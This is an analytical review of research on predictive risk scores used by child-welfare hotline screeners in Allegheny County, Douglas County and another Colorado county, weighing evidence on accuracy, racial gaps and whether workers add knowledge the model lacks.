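Between August 2016 and December 2017, a technical fault made the tool show incorrect scores for some referrals, which allowed researchers to test how closely screeners followed the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screeners' decisions with the scores they had seen and with the correct scores. The decisions matched the correct scores better, according to the summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Screeners had not simply ignored the tool, however, since after its introduction their decisions as a whole had moved closer to the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

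The test was mild, because screeners had few chances to be badly misled. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals and that the displayed score was generally close to the true one.

Kawakami and colleagues take the result as a sign that workers checked the score against information the model could not use, and their own observations show workers doing so. But this result has a simpler explanation. Screeners could read many of the records used to calculate the score. Suppose the fault left three earlier referrals out of the calculation, so that a family's score fell from 17 to 12. A screener who had just read about those referrals might screen the family in without suspecting that the score was wrong. Knowledge from outside the records would move decisions towards the correct score only where it agreed with the records. The study is therefore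 good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they used information the model lacked.

### How good is the gut?

County officials doubt that intuition alone is safe. "The gut isn't just that good at this," Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, says in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* She argues that nobody can sort through so much information unaided in the time available, and the hotline makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. According to the county's figures, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones before the tool was introduced. Those figures use the model's own ranking to measure risk, so they show how far screeners departed from that ranking, but not whether the screeners or the model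 were right.

A better argument for the county's view is that screeners get little feedback. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not learn what happened to families after a recommendation, except in rare cases of a death or near-death. Kahneman and Klein would not expect even twenty years of work under those conditions to produce good forecasts.

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more. They counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. On that measure, the rule was right for 51.0 percent of children, and the workers, who could see the score, were right for 46.5 percent. The workers' decisions differed from the rule's for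 roughly 36 percent of children. By Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, the workers were right in about 44 percent of those cases, so they would have been right more often if they had followed the rule.

However, the measure favours the tool because it uses the kinds of outcome the tool was trained to predict, while the workers were asking about safety that week. Cheng and colleagues say this scores the workers on a task they were not doing. The screening decision also affects the outcomes. An investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, and a family that the county turns away may be more likely to appear in a new report.

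Other evidence compares workers who had the tool with workers who did not. In a 2019 evaluation of the first version, commissioned by the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that decisions to screen in had become more accurate, and that decisions to screen out may have become slightly less so. According to the blog Child Welfare Monitor's account of the evaluation, *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), part of the gain later disappeared, and the tool stopped a decline in the share of referrals that the county investigated.

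Rittenhouse and colleagues are more positive. They counted missed cases, meaning screened-out referrals in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals about white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those about Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also fell, by 18 percent for each group. Missed cases fell only in the high-risk range, so the default for high scores seems to have mattered a great deal. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it.

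### Two findings on race

More than half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, while 13.5 percent of its population is Black. Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers reduced a racial disparity in the tool, and Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the tool reduced a racial disparity among workers. The papers made different comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues' data contain both. The table gives the share of children screened in, leaving out referrals in which screeners had no choice.

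| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical), August 2016 to May 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The gap would be 20 points if the county let the software decide. The 11.3-point gap is the relevant one for judging whether the county should have introduced the tool at all. Workers with the tool had a smaller gap than either.

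Cheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers actually ordered. That cut-off gives nearly the largest gap of any they tried, but the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off from 10 upwards. The workers don't seem to have aimed for a smaller gap. They disagreed with the rule in both directions for both groups. For Black children, they screened out 22.3 percent against the rule and screened in 13.1 percent against it. For white children, they screened out 17.6 percent against the rule and, going by the study's totals, screened in about 19.5 percent against it. Most of the supervisors and some screeners said they did not consider a family's race, while five screeners said they did so to allow for bias in who gets reported.

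Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2010 to 2019, and counted referrals instead of individual children. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child. Afterward, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among referrals with similar scores and circumstances, the gap had been 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1, or about half. In the highest range of scores, it narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. The county's 2024 summary reported an 83 percent reduction for high-risk referrals, a figure taken from an earlier draft of the paper.

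An invented example shows how advice with a gap of 20 points could help workers reduce a gap of 11. Suppose that 60 of every 100 Black children and 40 of every 100 white children have high scores. If the software decided alone and screened in only the high scorers, the gap would be 20 points. Workers without the tool screen in 70 percent of the high-scoring Black children, 50 percent of the high-scoring white children, and 30 percent of everyone else. That makes 54 Black children and 38 white children, a gap of 16. With the tool, they screen in 75 percent of high scorers and 25 percent of the rest, regardless of race. That makes 55 Black children and 45 white children, a gap of 10. The gap shrinks because the tool leads workers to treat children with the same score more alike, and it stays below 20 because workers don't always follow the score.

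The high-risk default probably accounts for much of the reduction in Allegheny's racial gap, as the largest change came in the range where it applies. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less between screeners once they had the tool. The overall gap partly returned in later years, but the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted.

The studies differ on how the gap narrowed. In the table, investigations rose for both groups, but faster for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' uncontrolled comparison, the screen-in rate fell by about four points for referrals with Black children and hardly changed for the others. The starting dates probably explain much of the difference. If the screen-in rate had been declining for years before 2016, as the county's evaluation found, a comparison that starts in 2015 will show a rise and one that starts in 2010 may not.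 Logan Stapleton, a co-author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told the Pulitzer Center that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families". That is compatible with a smaller gap, which can come from investigating more white families.

Neither study can prove that the tool caused the change in screening, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and Cheng and colleagues note other policy changes around the same time. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of abuse referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score. Relative to that group, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48 percent, although the statistical evidence was only moderate.

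### Records of past surveillance

Treating families with the same score alike is fair only if the same score means the same level of danger. Critics argue that it doesn't, because the score reflects how much attention agencies have already given a family. The county has far more records on people who have used public clinics, appeared in court or been the subject of earlier calls than on people who could pay for help privately. According to StateScoop's article, a United Nations report makes much the same complaint, that such tools rely on data and surveillance in ways that can do the most harm to poor and minority families.

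Nine of the 13 workers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had little. One said that families with private insurance go to private therapists, whose notes never reach the county. Another had a referral about a white 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in and had never reported the family. The screener believed that a Black family would have been reported. A report would have changed the family's file, and perhaps its score.

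The county can answer part of this. According to its documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families without benefits, and the tool has not used benefit records at all since 2018. Dalton accepts that the data contain biases but maintains that workers make less biased decisions with the tool than on instinct alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues found support for this in screening decisions, though they acknowledge that no screening tool can correct for differences in who gets reported.

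Removing benefit records does not solve the problem, because the tool still uses public mental health and drug treatment records. A mother who sought help for her drinking at a public clinic has a record that can raise her score, while a mother who drinks just as much but pays a private therapist does not. The hospital injury data show that high scores go with more harm on average, but a screener cannot tell from them whether the second mother's low score means that her children are safe or only that the county has never had reason to look into her family.

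## Douglas County: what caseworkers said when the score disagreed with them

Douglas County, Colorado, is a wealthy suburb of Denver, where many families can presumably afford private help that doesn't appear in public records. Its caseworkers began using a risk score in February 2019. The county also let researchers film the meetings where caseworkers discussed new referrals. The transcripts therefore show what workers told each other while deciding, whereas Allegheny's screeners were explaining their decisions to visitors. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is based on 41 usable recordings out of 52, covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned some of these referrals to teams that could see the score.

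### A score for the end of the discussion

Under Colorado's rules, a group called a RED team ("read, evaluate, direct") screens most referrals. At least one supervisor and two caseworkers meet in the morning to go through the previous day's reports. In the recorded meetings, they spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral, including three on the family's past dealings with the agency and the courts, four and a half on the new report, and just under three on debate.

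The score runs from 1 to 20, as in Allegheny, and ranks children by their predicted chance of removal from home within 24 months. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, explain how they built the model. They took past referrals, mostly from neighbouring counties, and fitted a logistic regression with 460 predictors. Such a model multiplies each predictor *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

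log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₆₀*x*₄₆₀

With so many predictors, an ordinary regression can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. The builders therefore used the lasso, a form of regression that chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|*b*₁| + … + |*b*₄₆₀|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A predictor gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, so many weights are exactly zero. A model made of many decision trees ranked children better, but the builders preferred the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

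Of the 460 predictors, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits and 155 its history with child welfare agencies. Only 26 concern the current referral, and these count the people on it and note their roles, such as whether the child is the alleged victim or a sibling. The score leaves out what the caller said had happened, partly because a regression needs numbers and most of what matters in a report is free text. The county taught its staff to treat the score as a summary of the family's history, which they could consider alongside the report they had just read.

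In a four-week trial, the county tried revealing the score before the team's discussion and then after it. Some staff worried that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought. The county decided that teams should reach a decision before looking at the score, and could then change it. This order also let the researchers see in the transcript when a team changed its decision after seeing the score. In Allegheny, it was often unclear whether a screener had made up her mind before seeing the score.

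### Five kinds of contextual knowledge

Workers who disagreed with a score often attributed the disagreement to information the tool lacked. Eiermann and colleagues list five kinds of knowledge that workers drew on, the first being how far to trust the person who made the report. Teams believed police officers and healthcare workers but repeatedly doubted young children and divorcing adults. The county already records who makes each report, so a model could use that information. But a model that learned from past decisions to discount what young children say could do harm, since a small child may be the only witness to abuse at home.

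Teams also knew what help a family was already getting. For four decisions to screen out, they cited a social worker already in contact with the family or an existing referral to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules let workers take up new concerns within an open assessment. The tool had some of this information, including ten predictors for open court and child welfare cases. But an open case may raise a child's chance of removal and still make a second investigation pointless, because someone is already visiting. A model that predicts removal does not estimate how much difference another visit would make.

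Some circumstances worried workers mainly in combination, such as drug use while breastfeeding or a fight while under a restraining order. One caseworker said that a parent's regular drinking was not enough for an investigation, but that it would be different if the child said her parents drove her while drunk. A regression adds up its predictors, so it captures a combination only if the builders enter it as a separate predictor. But none of this is tacit knowledge, since the caseworker stated the rule in a sentence and a checklist could include it.

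Custody arrangements mattered because children move between parents, stay with grandparents, or live for a while with a parent's new partner. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight, and left out a new step-parent the child was temporarily living with. Allegheny's screeners had the same complaint about absent fathers, but here a record of who lives with the child would help less, because a model would still have little data on a step-parent with no history in the state's records.

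The last kind is a sense of what is normal for a child of a given age, and for parents under strain from poverty, mental illness or a new baby. It is the hardest of the five to put on a form and the most likely to differ between workers and places. Caseworkers in a county with a poverty rate under 4 percent may have based their idea of ordinary parenting on unusually well-off families.

### "Sober for two weeks" and a score of 19

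One report alleged that a child's parents abused alcohol, but added that they had been "sober for two weeks". The team thought the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol", and reasoned that the tool could not take such a recent change into account. The team was right that the tool had no information about the two weeks of sobriety, but the tool also had none about the drinking alleged in this report. Drinking could have raised the score only if it had led to earlier referrals. If something else in the family's history raised the score, the parents' sobriety was not a reason to discount it.

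If a parent really has gone two weeks without drinking, the child is safer tonight. It is much weaker evidence that the child will be safe over the next two years, especially if only the parents vouch for it. A form could easily ask for the date of the last drink. But both model builders and caseworkers would need to know what happened to many such families to learn how well two weeks of sobriety predicts a child's safety, and caseworkers seldom find out.

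Another report alleged physical neglect and poor supervision of a boy who scored 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because there was no sign that the boy was malnourished for lack of food, he had soap, if only in small pieces, and he had eventually got home from school. The team screened the referral out.

These are reasons to think that the allegations were not serious enough to investigate. The county had told staff in training that the score did not measure whether allegations met the threshold for opening a case, and that they could screen out referrals with high scores. The team could therefore have accepted the 19 and still closed the referral. Food and soap do not show that the score was wrong, because it summarised the family's history. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was only 35 percent, so a high score did not mean that removal was likely.

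Older referrals give some idea of the risk the team took. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for children referred in 2016 and early 2017, before the county had the tool. Workers had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20. Of those screened out, 27 percent were referred again and entered care within two years. The figure for a 19 is probably somewhat lower. Still, the team was in effect betting that this boy was not one of them, and a few pieces of soap are weak evidence for that. An investigation might not have prevented a later removal, though, and might even have led to an earlier one.

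Caseworkers also justified screening out a referral that scored 19 by saying that concerns about the parents' substance use were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. The model's predictors include earlier referrals and whether the agency screened them in. So the workers were mostly giving known facts less weight than the model did, and Grove and Meehl would expect the formula to weigh those facts better.

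### What the scores changed

When a score matched the team's decision, the workers said it made sense and went on to the next referral. They found scores in the middle of the range less useful. A team that was unsure about a complicated referral looked up the score, saw an 8, and didn't find it helpful. A worker on another referral called a 12 "a very neutral number".

However, an 8 meant a low predicted chance of removal, not a neutral result. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, which was below 5 percent for every score under 9. Workers seem to have treated the score as a mark out of 20, with 10 as the point of greatest doubt, and they never discussed the percentages. Their impatience with middle scores was still partly reasonable, because the predicted rates for those scores differed only moderately.

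Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable screening it out. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation of both. In both cases, the score led the team to act on a doubt they might otherwise have let go, although it gave them no new facts about the child's injuries or the alleged abuse.

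The researchers also tested whether referrals with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation, and found no significant association (β = −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04, *p* = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that the scores rarely made workers reconsider. The result supports this only weakly, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06. A score ten points higher could therefore go with anything from 60 percent lower odds of an investigation to 80 percent higher odds.

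Such a test also cannot isolate the effect of seeing a score. Workers who had never seen one might still investigate high-scoring families more often, because they read much of the same history the model uses. If the true association is close to zero, the teams' decisions had little to do with the model's ranking, which would fit workers who decide mainly on the current report.

### Doubts about unwelcome scores

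Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker question a score that agreed with the team's decision. Suppose two families have just moved to Colorado and both score 2 because the state has no records on them. One report is about a dirty kitchen, and the team screens it out, reassured by the 2. The other is about a broken arm, and the team screens it in, dismissing the 2 because the family has no history. The team is right to discount a score based on missing records, but the same objection applies to the family with the dirty kitchen.

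Workers also based some of their arguments on mistaken ideas about the tool. They had attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. Many expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score. Teams looked up court records themselves, but the tool had no data on parents' criminal records. One worker thought a score was probably low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, which could not have affected the score. In a guessing game, a worker predicted a score of 8, learned that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8".

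A team can explain a score wrongly and still make a sound decision. One team investigated because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, which was a good reason whatever the team believed about the score. The transcripts end with the decision, so they cannot show whether the workers' judgements or the model's scores were more accurate for these families. The model's builders have some evidence that high scores are associated with serious harm. In records from the Denver area, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to appear later in a fatal or near-fatal case. For Black children the ratio was only 1.4, and the numbers were too small to distinguish that from no difference. A team that almost never reconsiders after seeing a score of 19 is therefore probably ignoring some useful information, but this does not show which of its decisions were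 wrong.

Thea Snow, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, sorted such responses into four kinds in Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a British government blog. Workers may combine a tool's advice with their expertise, combine it with their biases, ignore it or defer to it. Snow illustrates these with an invented screener called Molly. In the example of expertise, a child rated low risk has missed a week of school. Molly, who has 20 years' experience, finds the mother so erratic on the phone that she suspects acute psychosis and escalates the case. In the example of bias, neighbours have heard shouting and crying, and the rating is again low. Molly escalates the case because she heard that morning about a child who died after similar reports.

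In both examples Molly overrides a low rating because of other cases she remembers. A colleague listening to her could not easily tell whether she was showing expertise or bias, and readers of the Douglas County transcripts have the same difficulty. The remark that the boy "eventually made it home" might reflect long experience of what children that age do or be an excuse for closing a tiresome referral.

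Snow then did fieldwork with practitioners in children's services. According to slides from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, more than a third of them were ignoring their tool, deference was very uncommon, and bias persisted. Snow notes that the study was small. Douglas County's workers rarely deferred to their tool either, but they did look up the score and discuss it, and they usually kept their decision. Snow recommends building workers' understanding of a tool, which might have helped here. A team that knew the score left out the new allegations would have had less reason to call it inflated when those allegations turned out to be mild.

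### The county's randomized trial

The meetings were part of a larger randomized trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-wrote the transcript study. According to their abstract for *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, a 2024 American Economic Association conference session, they asked whether access to the score changed decisions to investigate, later referrals, foster care placements and the time workers took. Each morning an administrator used an online randomizer to choose which teams would see scores, and the other teams worked as before.

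Access to the score had small effects in the trial. It cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. That is roughly half a minute at the pace of the recorded meetings. Eiermann and colleagues found that teams with scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. In both of the changed decisions in the transcripts, a high score made the team more cautious, which fits this pattern.

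The trial could not establish whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025) explain in *Better Together?* that disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomization left it with too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. Their own trial, in another county, found fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The randomization in Douglas County may also have hidden some of the tool's effect on decisions. The county drew its teams from about 30 frontline staff and 10 supervisors and changed their membership daily, so the same caseworker could see scores on Monday and work without them on Tuesday. If she learned from Monday's scores to take a long family history more seriously, she would probably do so on Tuesday too, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

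Workers elsewhere have responded more strongly to a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors received the score alongside the case records, while the Douglas County teams saw it only after they had decided. That may explain part of the difference, but the supervisors were also making a different decision, and neither trial tested the timing of the score.

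## A Colorado field trial: do workers and the score do better together?

The Douglas County trial could not establish whether scores made children safer, but a trial in another Colorado county came closer. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills compared children whose screening teams could see a risk score with children whose teams could not. The trial covered 4,681 children named on 2,832 referrals. The county is one of the largest in the state, and it is richer than the national average and 92 percent white. The February 2026 version of their paper corrects some results in earlier drafts.

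### Randomizing families instead of teams

The county's screening worked much like Douglas County's. Teams of about five investigated about 30 percent of the children they discussed. The model was again a lasso regression based mainly on the family's history rather than the new allegation, and it had an AUC of 0.76. A score of 1 meant a predicted chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 meant 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent.

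Douglas County's teams decided first and looked at the score afterwards, but in this county a team member read the allegation aloud, looked up the score and shared it with the others before the team deliberated. The score could therefore influence what they discussed as well as whether they changed their minds.

The trial randomized households, whereas Douglas County had randomized teams. Workers saw no score for a family in the control group, even if someone reported the family again four months later. Almost every control child therefore went through the whole trial without workers seeing a score, which makes it reasonable to compare the two groups' health months afterwards. As in Douglas County, the same workers handled both groups, so they could have applied what they learned from the scores to control families. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, but their checks were imprecise.

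Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it. The teams' notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where one was available. The main results compare all families whose teams could see a score with all families whose teams could not, so the first group includes families whose teams never looked at the score.

### Fewer hospital visits

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state, rather than removals or new reports. They counted visits starting 30 days after a child entered the trial, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor in the first weeks.

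Children in the control group had 166 injury-related hospital visits per 1,000 children. Access to the score reduced this by 34, or 21 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer visits to 3 more (*p* = 0.068), so the data are compatible with a very large benefit, but only barely with none.

Injuries were one of six outcomes that the researchers had listed in advance. The others were urgent admissions, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, visits for assault or self-harm, and visits where a doctor recorded maltreatment. All six fell, though none of the declines was significant at the usual 5 percent level. To combine them, the researchers put each child's count *x* on a common scale,

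*z* = (*x* − control group mean) / control group standard deviation,

and averaged the six values of *z*. They then rescaled the average so that it, too, had a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a visit of a rare kind, such as one for confirmed maltreatment, moves this "harm index" more than a visit of a common kind.

Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. The researchers had not decided in advance how to combine the six outcomes, which matters when a result is this close to the significance threshold. Several other combinations gave similar results, but a count that included each visit only once fell by 13 percent (*p* = 0.10).

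Much of the benefit seems to have gone to a few badly harmed children. About 15 children per 1,000 in the control group fell in the worst 1 percent of the index across both groups, compared with about 6 per 1,000 in the group with scores (*p* = 0.004), a difference of roughly 20 children. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance either, and it rests on few children. They found no clear change in new reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

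### Effects by race and income

Without the score, Hispanic children and children whose families received food stamps had more harm on the index than other children. Black children did too, but the trial included only 170 of them, and the estimate is very uncertain. Access to the score narrowed all three gaps by more than half, though chance could account for each change (*p* = 0.16 for Hispanic children, 0.17 for children on food stamps and 0.55 for Black children). An earlier draft reported a highly significant result for the gaps taken together, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a problem with a software command and withdrew it.

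The score had a more striking effect on who was investigated. Among children in the lower half of the risk scores, control teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With access to the score, the gap almost disappeared. Workers may have been treating low-risk Black families as if they were riskier, and seeing the score may have corrected this. But some of the groups in this comparison had only about two dozen children, and the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which uses the full range of scores, could not distinguish the change from zero. The gap narrowed, as it did in Allegheny County, but this trial is weak evidence about the size of the change.

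### What the teams talked about

Teams with access to the scores did not investigate more children, and investigation rates were nearly the same at every score with or without the tool. A draft of the paper had reported that teams with the tool investigated high-scoring children slightly less often, but that result came from including 544 children whose teams had no access to the tool.

Instead, the teams with scores chose different children to investigate. The children they screened out later experienced 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those control teams screened out (*p* < 0.1). Neither group was investigated at that point, so the difference must reflect which children the teams screened out. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children chosen by teams with scores, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators had not been told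 the scores, so they had no obvious reason to examine one group more closely.

Grimon and Mills propose that the score saved workers effort, which could explain how it improved decisions even when workers didn't follow it. A family with eight earlier referrals has a long, disorderly file, and a team has perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. If the score summarizes the file, the team can focus on what the caller has just said and on whether things at home have changed. The workers may also have asked which families a visit would help, as Douglas County's teams did when a social worker was already in contact with the family.

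The researchers used a program to sort the team notes into 131 topics, then tried to guess from the topics whether a team had seen a score. The guesses had an AUC of about 0.55, only slightly better than chance but enough to show that the discussions had changed. Teams with scores were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time (*p* = 0.039).

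These results fit the proposed explanation, but they also fit others. The list of words about time includes "new", "current" and "sober", which describe a family's present situation, but also "history", "past" and "previous". An overall rise in the use of these words could mean that teams gave the file more attention rather than being freed from it. The tool also showed a separate score for each child, which could by itself prompt someone to mention a brother or sister. Discussions did not become noticeably shorter, though teams may have spent any time they saved on other questions.

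The benefits were concentrated in difficult referrals, such as those whose notes contained "unclear" or a question mark and those that took at least 15 minutes. Help with a long file should matter most in these cases. But children in these referrals also suffered more harm to begin with, so any improvement had more room to show.

### Could the score have done better alone?

If the score improved decisions, the county might have gained even more by basing them on the score alone. The trial had no group where it did this, because state law requires the county to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's history, and forbids it to investigate allegations that would not amount to abuse or neglect even if true. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of control children with the highest scores.

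The workers' decisions were almost unrelated to the scores, so of every 100 control children the two methods would agree on roughly 58. Both would investigate about 9 and both would screen out about 49. The hospital records already show what happened to those children. The difficulty lies with the other 42:

| | Score would investigate | Score would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | 9 | 21 |
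| **Workers screened out** | 21 | 49 |

For the 21 whom only the workers investigated, the researchers assumed that screening them out would have done no harm. This favours the score, since some of those investigations probably helped. For the 21 whom only the score would investigate, the researchers had to guess how much good an investigation would do, so they tried a range of values. They subtracted the assumed benefit from each child's harm, but never let the harm fall below the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

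Under these generous assumptions, children still did slightly better with workers who could see the score than they would have done with the score alone, though the difference was well within the margin of error. This advantage disappeared only if a visit reduced harm by a standard deviation or more, about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The abstract says that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but the estimates for children's health support a weaker claim, that handing the decision to this score would probably not have brought a large improvement.

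A compulsory rule for the highest scores, like the default in Allegheny County, also looks unpromising here. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and were screened out later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1 (*p* = 0.070 for the difference), so such a rule would have had few badly harmed children left to identify. It is easier to estimate which families would have been investigated if decisions had followed the score, because this requires no guess about the benefit of a visit. Investigators would have visited significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than they did under the workers' decisions.

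Experiments in other fields give reason for caution about combining people with software. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the stronger party when it was the people and underperform it when it was the AI. Grimon and Mills think the county they studied resembles the favourable cases, because its workers had information the model lacked and knew they had it. Their trial randomized only the comparison between workers with the score and workers without it.

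### A test for knowledge the model lacks

A worker may correctly notice what Meehl called "broken legs", facts that a formula leaves out but that should change its prediction, and still be less accurate than the formula overall. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot settle whether she has useful information that is missing from the model. A more precise question is whether workers' judgements predict the outcome among cases that the model scores the same.

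Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Let *X* be everything the model uses, *Ŷ* the worker's judgement and *Y* the outcome. If the worker adds nothing, then *Ŷ* gives no further information about *Y* once *X* is known, written *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*.

Suppose an analyst finds ten pairs of children. The children in each pair have the same records, and so the same score, but a worker rated one of them at higher risk, perhaps because of something in the caller's voice. One child in each pair later came to harm. If the worker's ratings added no information to the records, the harmed child would be equally likely to have had the higher or the lower rating.

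In nine of the ten pairs, the harmed child is the one the worker had rated higher. If the ratings were no better than coin tosses, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely results. One of these has all ten pairs right and ten have exactly nine right, so the probability of a result at least this good would be 11/1,024, or about 1 in 93. The analyst would conclude that the worker probably knew something the model's score did not reflect. With larger samples and finer ratings, a computer runs the same test by repeatedly swapping ratings within pairs at random and counting how often the shuffled ratings fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones.

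The test does not show what the worker knew, and a worker can pass it and still be less accurate than the model. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with intestinal bleeding. The doctors were using information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. In such a case it may be best to combine the doctors' judgement with the score.

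In child protection, two families will seldom match on every predictor when a model uses hundreds of them. Families new to the agency, who made up 29 percent of the Colorado sample, would be the easiest to match. An analyst could accept near matches, but a worker might then get credit for noticing a difference that was already in the records.

A more serious problem is that workers act on their judgements. The worker in the example only gave ratings. Suppose she also sent an investigator to every child she rated higher, and in six of her nine correct pairs the visit prevented the harm. Neither child in those six pairs comes to harm, so the pairs no longer count. She is right in three of the remaining four, and someone guessing would do at least that well 5 times in 16. Her knowledge was as good as before, but acting on it removed most of the evidence for it.

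With removal as the outcome, the error goes the other way. Investigations can themselves lead to removals, so workers who randomly chose which families to investigate would still appear to have insight.

One way to avoid both problems is to use an outcome that was fixed before anyone decided. Grimon and Mills measured prior harm by the children's hospital visits in the 180 days before the referral, which the model did not use and the teams could not look up. Among children scoring 16 to 20, those whom control teams investigated had 0.24 standard deviations *less* prior harm than those they screened out. When teams had access to the score, the two groups had about equal prior harm.

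Grimon and Mills rightly count this as better targeting. But it looks more like the correction of a mistake than proof of hidden expertise, since even with the score the teams did no better than chance on this measure. The control teams' choices may still have been reasonable, because many high-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation, and those may have been the children with the most hospital visits. This is also only a rough version of the matched-pair test, because scores from 16 to 20 cover a wide range of families.

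Nobody seems to have run the full test on the kinds of knowledge that Eiermann and colleagues heard workers use in Douglas County, such as who can be believed and who really lives with the child. An agency could run it by asking workers to record a rating for every referral, and then looking only at groups in which the rating could not affect what happened next, such as allegations that the agency must investigate by law.

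### Smaller effects in a second county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a very similar model in a large, unnamed county in the western United States. Vaithianathan led the development of the tools in both counties. For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. The researchers had about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one referral. Far fewer had the details they needed, so their main regressions use between 6,845 and 22,804 records.

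They report that access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and to assign more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive track. In the simplest regression, the overall investigation rate was 3.6 percentage points lower when teams had access to the score. With all their controls, the estimate for the lowest-risk group was about the same size but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

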